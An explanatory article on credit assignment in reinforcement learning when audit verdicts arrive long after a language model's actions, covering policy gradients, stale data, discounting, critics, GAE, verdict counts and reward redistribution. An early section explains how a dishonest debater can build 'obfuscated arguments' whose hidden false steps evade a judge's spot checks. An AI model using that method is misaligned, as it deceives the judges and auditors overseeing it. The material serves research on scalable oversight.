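# Credit assignment when oversight feedback arrives long after the action

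## Two kinds of delay between an action and its verdict

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a person or another program scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models' mathematical reasoning, programming and use of software tools. It is simplest when each score arrives right after an action and concerns only that action. Often, one score covers a long chain of actions, or it arrives after further training has changed the program. Someone then has to work out which actions deserve credit or blame, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*, and whether the score still applies to the current program.

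In debate, a training set-up, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Suppose a language model defends its answer with a 500-step argument. Its opponent suspects that the answer is wrong but cannot say where the argument fails. The judge, a fast language model, checks ten steps at random, finds no errors and awards the model the win, which the training algorithm immediately uses as a reward. The developer also sends the transcript to a human auditor, who spends half an hour on every step, or 250 hours in total, a little over six weeks of full-time work. By the time the auditor reports that step 212 is false and that the conclusion therefore fails, the model has gone through many more rounds of training.

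The judge's score is the *immediate reward*. The *verdict* is the auditor's finding after a slow, careful review. Training can use the verdict as a reward once it arrives.

### Why some errors surface only late

The judge in this case was not especially careless. If one step in 500 is false, ten random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between humans before human judges, a dishonest debater could often exploit these low odds by making what they called an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with a few false steps, for a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, though neither knows which steps are false.

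Building one is fairly mechanical. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim holds and that it supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim the same way. After many rounds of this, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough plausible false assumptions to support a false answer easily. The honest opponent can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

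Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because none is below some number X and none is above it. One of those two statements must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate in practice, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, because they believed they could construct dishonest arguments for all of them that a judge could not tell from honest ones. Banning long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest examples already had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument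 written out.

They had no fix at the time. The reliable way to separate the two kinds of argument was to check enough steps to rule out a flaw, which makes the audit slow. They also pointed to incorrect mathematical proofs that experts believed for years, so six weeks is not extreme. Their debaters were people, so the result doesn't show how readily a trained model would find the same strategy.

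### How a reward changes a policy

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model's weights determine its policy. The situation, or *state*, is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is usually the next token, a word or a piece of one. For systems that use tools over many turns, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, treats the model's whole response in a turn as one action. An *episode* is one complete run, here one debate. The *return* of an action is the total reward that follows it, though some methods give later rewards less weight. An *update* is one optimizer step that changes the weights.

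A return of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the usual return. Suppose the model wins 70% of its debates on questions like this one, so its average return is 0.7. This average can serve as a *baseline*, and the return minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. The judge's 1 gives an advantage of +0.3. If the auditor's 0 had arrived straight away, on the same scale, the advantage would have been −0.7.

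The policy gradient is the rule that turns these numbers into a change of weights. In its common form it reads

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\hat A_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

θ stands for the weights, π for the policy, and n for the number of episodes in the batch; a and s are the action and the state at step t of episode i. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that state. The algorithm multiplies this direction by the estimated advantage, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude changes it more. It then sums these products, averages over episodes and updates the weights. In the debate, the immediate reward made the false step a little more likely.

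The baseline does not distort the result on average. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to one, so adding a constant to every return produces updates that cancel out. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this result without proof. It uses the same fact about probabilities to show that the algorithm can leave rewards that came before an action out of that action's return, because the action cannot influence them.

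The formula requires the episodes to come from the same policy π that the algorithm is about to change, and this condition matters a great deal when verdicts arrive late. Training on such episodes is *on-policy*. Training on episodes from another policy, including an older version of the same model, is *off-policy* and needs a correction.

Two descendants of this formula dominate the training of language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict returns, and these predictions serve as the baseline. To reuse each batch for several updates, PPO weights each action by the *importance ratio*, which is the probability of the action under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that took it. A *clipping* rule limits the update when this ratio is far from 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses no second network. Instead, the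 model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers.

### A long episode and a late verdict

In the debate, GRPO would reinforce 499 sound steps and one false step equally. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem. He observed that a chess game ends in a win or a loss, but only after the player has made a vast number of decisions. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are largely independent of each other, and that systems with such independent decisions are weak problem solvers.

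Minsky's example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that wrote other programs, each 64 instructions long, and reinforced each instruction separately whenever the whole program succeeded. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky put much of the blame on credit assignment, because a program's success depends on groups of instructions working together. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collected six recent restatements of the credit assignment question in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that they converge on Minsky's original.

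In Minsky's model, however, the trainer sends the reward signal shortly after the response, and he required reinforcement to affect only recent behaviour. An audit that takes six weeks breaks that condition, however long the episode was. There are therefore two separate delays. The *within-episode delay* is the number of actions between the one that mattered and the end of the episode being judged. The *arrival delay* is the number of policy updates between an action and the arrival of its verdict.

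Either can occur without the other. In the timelines below, v100 means version 100 of the policy, and each update produces a new version.

```
A LONG EPISODE WITH A PROMPT VERDICT

v100          turn 1, turn 2, turn 3 (the mistake), ... turn 64
v100          verdict: the task failed
v101          first version trained on that verdict

within-episode delay: 61 actions    arrival delay: 0 updates

A SHORT EPISODE WITH A LATE VERDICT

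v100          one action: approve a payment; the episode ends
v101 - v899   updates on other episodes
v900          verdict: the payment was fraudulent

within-episode delay: 0 actions     arrival delay: 800 updates
```

The length of the upper episode is realistic. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and remarks that a wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. An automatic test can mark such an episode as failed within seconds, before the policy changes, so the only difficulty is finding the turn at fault. In the payment example, the wrong action is known, but version 900 may give that action a very different probability than version 100 did, or may handle payments in another way altogether.

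The audited debate has both delays. The first is the 288 steps after the false one, and the second is however many updates the developer made during the audit. The auditor's verdict names step 212, which largely solves the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) defines the arrival delay as a number of episodes, d. The learner plays episode k with policy πᵏ but sees the feedback on that episode only at the end of episode k + d, when the policy in use is πᵏ⁺ᵈ. The policy that produced the action, πᵏ, is the *behaviour policy*, and πᵏ⁺ᵈ is the *current policy*. The number of updates between them is the *staleness* of the data. Learning without delay is the special case d = 0.

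An older line of research on delay concerns a different problem. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), following definitions that Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht published in 2003, separates three cases. With an observation delay of k steps, the agent's observation at time t reflects the state at time t − k. With an action delay, a choice made at time t takes effect at t + k. With a reward delay, the reward for an action comes some steps later. A robot with a lagging camera has an observation delay, so it must guess where its arm is now before it can decide how to move it. The debater has no observation delay, since it can see the whole debate so far when it writes the next step.

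Lancewicki and colleagues call the two settings "inherently different", and one difference is how much computation they require. When the agent sees the state late, planning is computationally hard even with full knowledge of the rules, and the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Late feedback doesn't create this difficulty, but it delays the agent's updates and leaves it to act and explore for a time without seeing results.

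### Why to count updates instead of weeks

Arrival delay is measured in policy updates, not in days. If the developer stopped all training on the day of the debate and resumed it when the auditor's verdict came in six weeks later, the arrival delay would be zero and the verdict would be as useful as an immediate one. But a developer who makes a thousand updates in an afternoon can have stale data by the evening.

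Lancewicki and colleagues bound the error that delay adds to their learner by how far the policy moved during the wait. In each state, they add up the absolute changes in the action probabilities between πᵏ and πᵏ⁺ᵈ. That movement depends on the step size of the updates and on how much other feedback the learner processed in the meantime, and the number of days does not appear in the proof. The proof covers problems with a finite list of states and one particular update rule, so its constants don't apply to a language model. Policy movement is still a sensible quantity to use there, because the policy gradient also fails on old data because the policy that acted is no longer the policy in training.

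Even a count of updates measures that movement only indirectly. Suppose each update raises the probability of some action by 0.1% of its current value. A thousand such updates multiply the probability by 2.7, while ten updates of 10% each multiply it by 2.6. If half of the thousand small updates raise the probability and half lower it, it ends about where it began. The movement also varies by subject. Six weeks of training on computer code might barely change how the model argues about physics, so an old verdict on a physics debate would still mostly apply, while one on the model's code could be badly out of date.

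### The record a late verdict needs

The developer can measure this movement only with information from the moment of the action. Four things have to be in storage when the verdict arrives:

- the full context, meaning everything the model had in front of it at each step: prompt, opponent's arguments, tool outputs and any hidden instructions;
- the actions themselves, as exact tokens, since the same visible text can sometimes divide into tokens in more than one way;
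- the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each of those actions when it took them;
- the version of the policy, with the sampling settings in force.

A policy gradient update needs the context and the actions, because it raises or lowers the probability of those actions in that context. A note that "debate 4,071 contained an error" isn't enough to train on. Correcting for staleness also requires the old probabilities. The correction that Lancewicki and colleagues propose compares the probability of the action under the behaviour policy with its probability under the policy in use when feedback arrives. The developer can compute the later probability when feedback arrives by running the stored text through the current model, but the earlier one has to come from the log. If the old policy gave the first token of step 212 a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.05,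 the importance ratio is 0.25, and the model has already moved well away from that wording before training on the auditor's feedback.

The developer can use the version number to work out how stale the data is and, if the old weights still exist, to recover missing probabilities. But keeping old weights takes much more storage than logging the probabilities when the tokens are generated. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes per version at two bytes per parameter, whereas an episode of 131,000 tokens needs about one megabyte for its tokens and their probabilities, at four bytes per number.

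Such a log is close to complete for a debate conducted entirely in text, but it may not be for an agent that uses outside tools. Zhang distinguishes three things that people loosely call replaying an episode: feeding the old text back into the model, resuming the exact internal state of the computation, and restoring the outside environment, such as a database or a web page, to what it was. A text log allows only the first. In a small example Zhang constructs, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action, the log does not show the coin, and the task always succeeds. Two worlds can then produce identical logs even though the action helps on average in one and does harm in the other. To test what would have happened had a coding agent acted differently, an auditor therefore also needs a snapshot of the files and services the agent was working with.

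## Discounting, value estimates and variance

Suppose the auditor's verdict has arrived and the log of the debate is complete. The training algorithm now has a single reward of 0 and 500 steps that could have led to it. The credit each step receives depends on how the algorithm weights distant rewards and whether it has a learned prediction to compare with the verdict. Neither choice removes all the noise that comes from judging a long episode with a single number, and that noise largely determines how many audits the developer has to pay for.

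### What a discount factor does to a distant reward

Many reinforcement learning methods shrink a reward a little for every step that separates it from the action. They multiply it once per step by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With r for the reward at each step, the return of the action at step t is

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A reward k steps after the action therefore keeps γᵏ of its weight, which falls slowly at first and then collapses:

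| Steps from action to reward | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 |

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the rule of thumb that discounting amounts to ignoring effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps to appear. That is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

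The effect of discounting depends heavily on what counts as a step. The software agent that makes a mistake at turn 3 of 64 writes 131,000 tokens in all. If the algorithm discounts by a factor of 0.99 per turn, the final verdict reaches turn 3 with 54% of its weight. About 125,000 tokens separate turn 3 from the verdict (assuming turns of equal length), so if the algorithm discounts per token, even a factor of 0.999 leaves less than 10⁻⁵⁴ of the weight.

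Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it can express a preference for early rewards. Schulman and colleagues instead use it to reduce noise. They aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward, but accept some error about delayed effects to get a steadier estimate.

The exponent counts steps inside the episode, not days or policy updates. In the payment example, the approval was the last action of its episode, so the fraud report keeps its full weight, γ⁰ = 1, even though it came 800 updates later. If the training program instead adds the verdict as a reward at whatever step the model has reached when the report arrives, the formula discounts the verdict by every step since the payment and also credits unrelated actions. Attaching the verdict to the last step of the stored episode avoids both errors. Changes in the policy can be a good reason to trust an old verdict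 less, but γ doesn't measure those changes.

### Why language-model training rarely discounts

Developers of language models mostly set γ to 1, which means no discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common and explains that a response has a finite length, so its total reward cannot grow without limit.

A discount would also favour short answers. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 200 tokens is worth 0.82 at its first token, while one of 2,000 tokens is worth only 0.14. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for dropping the discount. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting γ below 1 and raising it to 1 during training, but rejects this as impractical. Rewards for language models usually come only at the end of a response, where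 the discount reduces them most. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives short episodes as another reason not to discount. Episodes are no longer short for agents that write 131,000 tokens, but the other reasons still apply, and the bias against long answers gets worse as episodes lengthen.

*GEM* (2025), which introduces a collection of training environments for language-model agents, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was larger or smaller. Lowering the discount factor γ led the model to finish in fewer turns, close to the roughly 5.6 that binary search takes. GRPO is incompatible with this incentive, so developers using GRPO tune the maximum number of turns instead.

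In the guessing game, an early success is better than a late one, but in an audited debate, a false step at the start of an argument ruins the conclusion as much as one near the end. A discount factor of γ = 1 therefore seems clearly right for audited debates.

### Passing a late reward back through predictions

Without a discount, the verdict reaches all 500 steps at full strength, including step 212. A *critic*, the second network in PPO, can help distinguish between them. It estimates the *value* of a state, V(s), which is the expected return from that state onward under the policy. If the critic predicts 0.7 before an action and 0.2 after it, the action probably did damage, and the algorithm can penalise it without waiting for the end of the episode.

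The critic first has to learn these values. In *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, it learns from its own later predictions. After each step, the algorithm computes the TD error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

and moves V(s_t) by a fraction α of that error. Every reward before the end of the debate is zero. If all predictions start at zero too, the first verdict changes only the value of the last state. The next time the model passes through the same states, the second-to-last value moves towards the last one, and so the news travels backwards.

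The alternative is *Monte Carlo* learning, which waits for the end of the episode and then moves the value estimate of every state visited towards the return that followed it. A single verdict then updates the estimates for all 500 steps at once.

The Monte Carlo target is right on average, but it varies widely between episodes because it includes every chance event in the rest of the episode. This is called high *variance*. A TD target includes the chance events of only one step and relies on the critic for the rest. If the critic is wrong, the target is wrong in the same direction every time, an error called *bias*. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data, while more data will average out noise.

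*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) examines how badly delay affects each method. For TD learning, it assumes that all values start at zero and that the only reward comes at the end. It proves that an action i steps before the last one receives its first update no earlier than episode i, and that this update is only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the first update 100 steps back is 10⁻¹⁰¹ times the reward. Eligibility traces, a standard remedy, carry each TD error back over many steps at once but weaken it by a constant factor per step, so the decay is still exponential.

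They concluded that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem covers only the first update, though, and the effects of later updates add up. If the agent takes the same path every time and the reward never varies, then with α = 0.1 the value 100 steps back gets halfway to its correct level after about 1,000 episodes. That is slow, but the growth is much slower than exponential. Their conclusion concerns agents whose paths vary, which visit any one state less often.

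A separate theorem covers Monte Carlo learning. Without a discount, a random event late in the episode adds to the variance of the return at every earlier state that can lead to it. The number of affected states grows with distance back from the event, exponentially at first and then linearly.

Their experiments agree with both results. They compared TD and Monte Carlo methods with RUDDER, the group's own method for moving a final reward to earlier steps. In one experiment, an agent on a grid could collect small immediate rewards for running away from a bomb, or take small penalties to reach it first and have a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. TD methods fell further behind RUDDER as the delay grew. In another, only the agent's first choice mattered, but later random events also affected the final reward, which made Monte Carlo learning slow. The group designed the tasks to expose these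 weaknesses and stored a separate value for each state and action, so the experiments show that the problems exist but give little evidence of how large they would be in a language model.

A critic for a language model differs in two helpful ways. It is a neural network, so a verdict on one debate also changes its predictions for similar text in others. And it need not learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Schulman and colleagues fitted their critic to full returns, and they noticed no difference when they tried targets closer to TD learning.

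In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that received a reward only once every 15 to 20 steps, for everything they had done since the last one. A standard critic is given only the robot's current state and action, but the coming reward also depends on earlier movements, so the critic averages over many possible histories, some of them from old policies. To fix this, they gave the critic the whole stretch since the last reward. In a text-only debate, a language model's critic already has that information, because the state is everything written so far. However, the critic's training targets are still noisy, as they were for the robots, because the reward is zero at nearly every step and then arrives all at once.

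### Generalized advantage estimation

Developers don't have to choose between one step and the whole episode. They can use the actual rewards for k steps and the critic's prediction after that. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed from earlier formulas, averages over all values of k. It gives the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Most terms cancel, which leaves

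$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 0, the advantage is that step's TD error. At λ = 1, it is the full return minus the critic's prediction. Values in between trade bias against variance.

λ looks like a second discount factor, but it shrinks the critic's later errors, whereas γ shrinks the rewards themselves. If the critic is exact, the whole expected effect of an action shows up in the TD error of that same step, and a low λ cuts away only noise. A λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate. A γ below 1 causes bias however good the critic is.

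The audited debate shows how much rides on the critic. Count each of the 500 steps as one action, set γ to 1, and let the critic predict 0.7 at the start. One possible critic has learned nothing about errors of this kind, and its prediction stays at 0.7 until the verdict of 0 arrives. A better one drops to 0.2 right after step 212 and stays there. GAE then produces these advantages:

| λ | Step 212, flat critic | Step 500, flat critic | Step 212, better critic | Step 500, better critic |
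|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | −0.0000003 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

With the flat critic and λ = 0.95, nearly all the blame goes to the last few dozen steps of the argument, which were sound, and almost none goes to the false step, step 212. With the better critic and λ = 0, the false step gets most of the blame. Raising λ with this critic spreads blame to the sound steps before the error. At λ = 0.95, step 211 gets −0.475, and at λ = 1, steps 1 to 212 all get −0.7.

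Unfortunately, the flat critic is more likely here, because in an obfuscated argument the critic would have to spot an error that both debaters and the judge missed. It might learn to do this from enough past audits, but the developer should check how well its predictions match the auditors' verdicts before relying on it.

The usual values of λ are a poor guide when feedback arrives late. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls 0.95 a common default for language models, which at γ = 1 carries credit back about 20 actions. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, the best values were 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. But the walker received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for its forward speed, so most mistakes soon affected the rewards. When the only feedback is one verdict at the end, λ = 1 is safer unless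 the critic is known to be accurate, because at λ = 1 a poor critic adds noise but doesn't, on average, shift blame to the wrong step.

Most language-model training already works this way, for other reasons. Yang and colleagues found that methods that use full returns and no critic dominate the field, and that few researchers have explored learning from later predictions. They note that some researchers argue for using critics in long tasks.

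### Why one verdict on a long episode is noisy

When every action receives the same advantage, the update from one episode of T actions is

$$\hat g=\hat A\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t,\qquad S_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to his own remarks on a podcast, Jang (2026) points out that with a single final reward, the formula is the same whether one treats the response as one long action or as T separate ones. Separate actions reduce the noise only when rewards arrive along the way, because the algorithm can then leave out rewards that came before an action. A final verdict comes after every action, so the algorithm can't leave it out for any of them.

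If only step 212 affects the verdict, the terms for the other 499 steps average to zero over many episodes, because a good verdict is as likely to follow one choice as another at those steps. They do not cancel in any single episode, though. If they are uncorrelated and similar in size, the variance of the update is proportional to the number of steps, T, while only the term for step 212 is useful.

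Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, n has to grow in proportion to T, so a 500-step debate needs roughly 500 times as many verdicts as a one-step answer. Jang counts T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of actions, or 124,750 covariances for 500 steps. If the terms tend to be positively correlated, the variance can grow as fast as T² rather than T.

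In most episodes, many actions each matter a little. The number of verdicts needed still grows with episode length, because all the actions contribute to the variance of a single verdict, which is at most 0.25 if the verdict is 0 or 1. Suppose each of T actions is an independent choice between two equally likely options, and switching options changes the chance of a good verdict by Δ. Each action then contributes Δ²/4 to the variance. The total cannot exceed 0.25, so Δ is at most 1/√T, which is about 4.5 percentage points for 500 actions and 1 point for 10,000.

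### How many verdicts a one-point effect takes

One percentage point is therefore a realistic effect for a single choice in a long episode. Say that option A leads to a good verdict 50.5% of the time and option B 49.5%. Each verdict has a variance of about 0.25, so the average of n independent verdicts has a variance of 0.25/n, and the difference between the averages for A and B has a variance of 0.5/n. For a measured gap of 0.01 to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, the developer needs

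$$n=0.5\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2=19{,}208$$

verdicts for each option, or 38,416 in all. At 250 hours per audit, that comes to 9.6 million hours, or about 4,800 years of full-time work.

The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, that the model picks both options equally often, that the rest of its behaviour stays the same throughout, and that the auditor makes no mistakes. Even under these assumptions, with 19,208 verdicts per option, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the real difference takes about 39,000 verdicts per option. If the auditor gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the one-point gap shrinks to 0.8 points, and the original calculation gives about 30,000 verdicts per option instead of 19,208.

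Fewer verdicts are needed when the effect is larger or when the verdicts nearly always agree. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a choice that changes the chance of a good verdict by ten points requires only 192 verdicts per option. If 95% of verdicts are good, detecting a one-point difference requires about 3,650 per option, although one point is then a fifth of the 5% that fail.

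A training algorithm updates the policy after every batch, however weak the evidence, without running this significance test. But the same arithmetic applies to the sum of its updates. The contribution from a real difference grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, and the random contribution grows with the square root of that number, so a one-point effect clearly exceeds the noise only after tens of thousands of verdicts. Training a neural network can help a great deal here, because if the same bad habit appears in thousands of different debates, verdicts on all of them count towards correcting it. The requirement is hopeless for one sentence in one debate, but may be manageable for a general tendency, such as asserting a lemma without proof.

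### What a baseline removes, and the problem of a single response

Baselines remove some of the noise. If the model wins 70% of its debates and the algorithm uses the raw return, the square of the number that multiplies each action's term averages 0.7. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 reduces this average to 0.21, so the developer needs less than a third as many verdicts for the same noise. A baseline helps less when the model wins less often. At a 5% win rate, it reduces the average by only 5%, from 0.05 to 0.0475. The figure of 19,208 verdicts already assumes a baseline.

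A baseline can also vary with the situation. Schulman and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline depends only on what came before the action. This is useful when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model wins 90% of its debates on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. With one overall baseline of 0.5, the variance is 0.25, and much of it comes only from which kind of question came up. Using a separate baseline for each kind reduces the variance to 0.09.

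GRPO gets this benefit without a critic by using each group's average score as the baseline for its question. If six of eight answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the good answers are 0.25 above the average and the bad ones are 0.75 below it. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the question's difficulty. The noise within each answer remains, because comparing whole answers doesn't show which tokens made the difference. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the group provides no training signal. At a success rate of 95%, this happens to about two thirds of groups of eight.

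A late audit usually covers one response. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, so in a group of one the advantage is zero and the result of a 250-hour audit would have no effect on training. To fill a group of eight, the developer would have to store the other seven answers and audit them too, for a total of 2,000 hours on one question.

The less expensive options all take the baseline from another source. A running average of past verdicts takes almost no work to compute, but it doesn't remove the variance caused by differences in question difficulty. In the example with easy and hard questions, the developer would need 2.8 times as many verdicts as with a separate baseline for each kind. A critic trained on earlier audits could predict the verdict for each question, and at λ = 1 its errors would add noise but no bias.

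The developer could also use the fast judge's average score on the model's other answers to the same question as a baseline, since those scores do not depend on the actions in the audited response. Fast judges tend to be too lenient, but an inaccurate baseline can still reduce noise. If the judge's average is 0.9 and careful auditors would pass only 60% of such answers, the mean squared difference between the audit result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the baseline is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a perfect baseline and 0.6 for none.

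## Finding which action a late verdict is about

The auditor in the debate reported that step 212 was false, so a person had already done the attribution. Many late verdicts are less specific. An experiment may contradict the debate's conclusion months later, and the training program receives only a 0 attached to the stored debate. An algorithm then has to work out which steps were at fault.

### When the verdict names the step

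When the verdict is tied to a named step, the training program can apply the whole advantage of −0.7 to the tokens of step 212 and nothing to the other 499 steps. This removes most of the noise from judging a long episode with one number, so the developer needs roughly as many verdicts as for a one-step answer. The only extra requirement is a log that shows which tokens belong to which step.

The step where an argument breaks is not always the action worth changing. Suppose step 212 of an obfuscated argument is false. Because the conclusion is also false, some other step would have had to be false if step 212 had been true. Penalising step 212 therefore discourages one unlucky guess. The more important choice was to defend this answer at all (if the model chose it), or to keep adding assumptions that nobody could check. It would help to ask auditors to identify both the first false step and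 the last point from which the model could still have produced a good argument.

The methods below are for verdicts on the whole episode.

### Moving the reward to the step that changed the prediction

RUDDER takes finished episodes and their returns as input. It trains a network to predict the final return at every step, from everything that has happened so far. The reward it then assigns to a step is the change in that prediction:

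$$\tilde r_t=g(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)-g(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Here g is the predicted return. If the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0 at step 212, that step gets a reward of −0.7. The policy gradient can use this number directly as the step's advantage. If it instead summed all the later rewards in the usual way, the −0.7 would also count against steps 1 to 211.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving rewards around like this leaves the best policies unchanged, because each episode's total reward stays the same. They also proved that the ideal redistribution gives each step the difference between two consecutive action values, where an action value is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. Under that redistribution, the expected future reward after every step is zero.

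This is close to the TD error of an exact critic. RUDDER differs in that its predictor learns by ordinary regression on finished episodes, not from its own later predictions. It still shares a critic's weakness. If the network can't recognise the false step, it assigns the blame to the end of the episode. A second problem, which the RUDDER paper calls explaining away, is that later states often carry traces of an earlier mistake, and the network may rely on those. If the last line of an argument states an absurd result, a network can predict failure from that line alone and assign no blame to the step that led to it.

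Adding RUDDER to PPO raised scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards. For language models, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a new predictor. It starts from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a whole response. This network computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the next layer. The method averages the weights in the last layer, rescales them to sum to one over the response, and gives each token that share of the score. Because the shares add up to the original score, the best policy does not change.

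They compared average reward during training on three tasks:

| Task and model | Reward by attention | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 6 billion parameters | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| One-turn dialogue, 7 billion parameters | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On dialogue, spreading the reward evenly achieved most of the gain, so the improvement came mainly from giving every token some reward. Attention mattered more for the film reviews, where spreading the reward evenly did worse than giving a single reward at the end.

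Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a share of the reward with the same sign. After a failed argument, the sound steps receive a penalty along with the false one, and the false step gets a larger share only if the reward model happened to attend to it. A human auditor has no attention weights, so the developer would first have to train a reward model on past audits, and that model would have to detect errors that a fast judge misses.

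### Asking how likely the action looks in hindsight

Suppose a model takes a certain action 30% of the time in some state, but the action appears in 60% of the episodes that pass through that state and fail. The action made failure twice as likely. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this comparison. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)}$$

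where u is the outcome and h is the probability, given that outcome, that the policy had chosen action a in state s. A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely. A ratio of 1 means that the action was irrelevant to it.

The input is a set of episodes with known outcomes. A second network, the hindsight model, learns to predict the action from the state and the outcome. For each available action, the algorithm multiplies each reward by the ratio of the action's probability under the hindsight model to its probability under the policy. This gives an estimate of the value of every available action, including those the policy didn't take.

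*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the choice of outcome u evolved. The 2019 version used a later state. Meulemans and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can fail when the later state reveals the action, because the hindsight model then gives probability 1 to the action taken and the method reduces to the plain policy gradient. Language models are an extreme case, because every later state contains the full text of the earlier actions. Meulemans and colleagues proposed Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), which uses the later reward as the outcome instead.

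COCOA still applies the ordinary policy gradient to the reward that arrives in the same step as the action, and this lets noise in. Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), Ramesh and colleagues' own method, applies the ratio to that reward as well:

$$\hat g=\sum_t\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{h_k(a\mid s_t,r_{t+k})}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}\,\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

In COCOA, the sum over k starts at 1. Ramesh and colleagues tested the difference on a choice between two actions whose average rewards differed by 1. The rewards had noise with a standard deviation of 5. With an exact hindsight model and a policy that picked both actions equally often, R-HCA cut the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. Such noisy rewards give little evidence about which action produced them, so R-HCA hardly updates on them.

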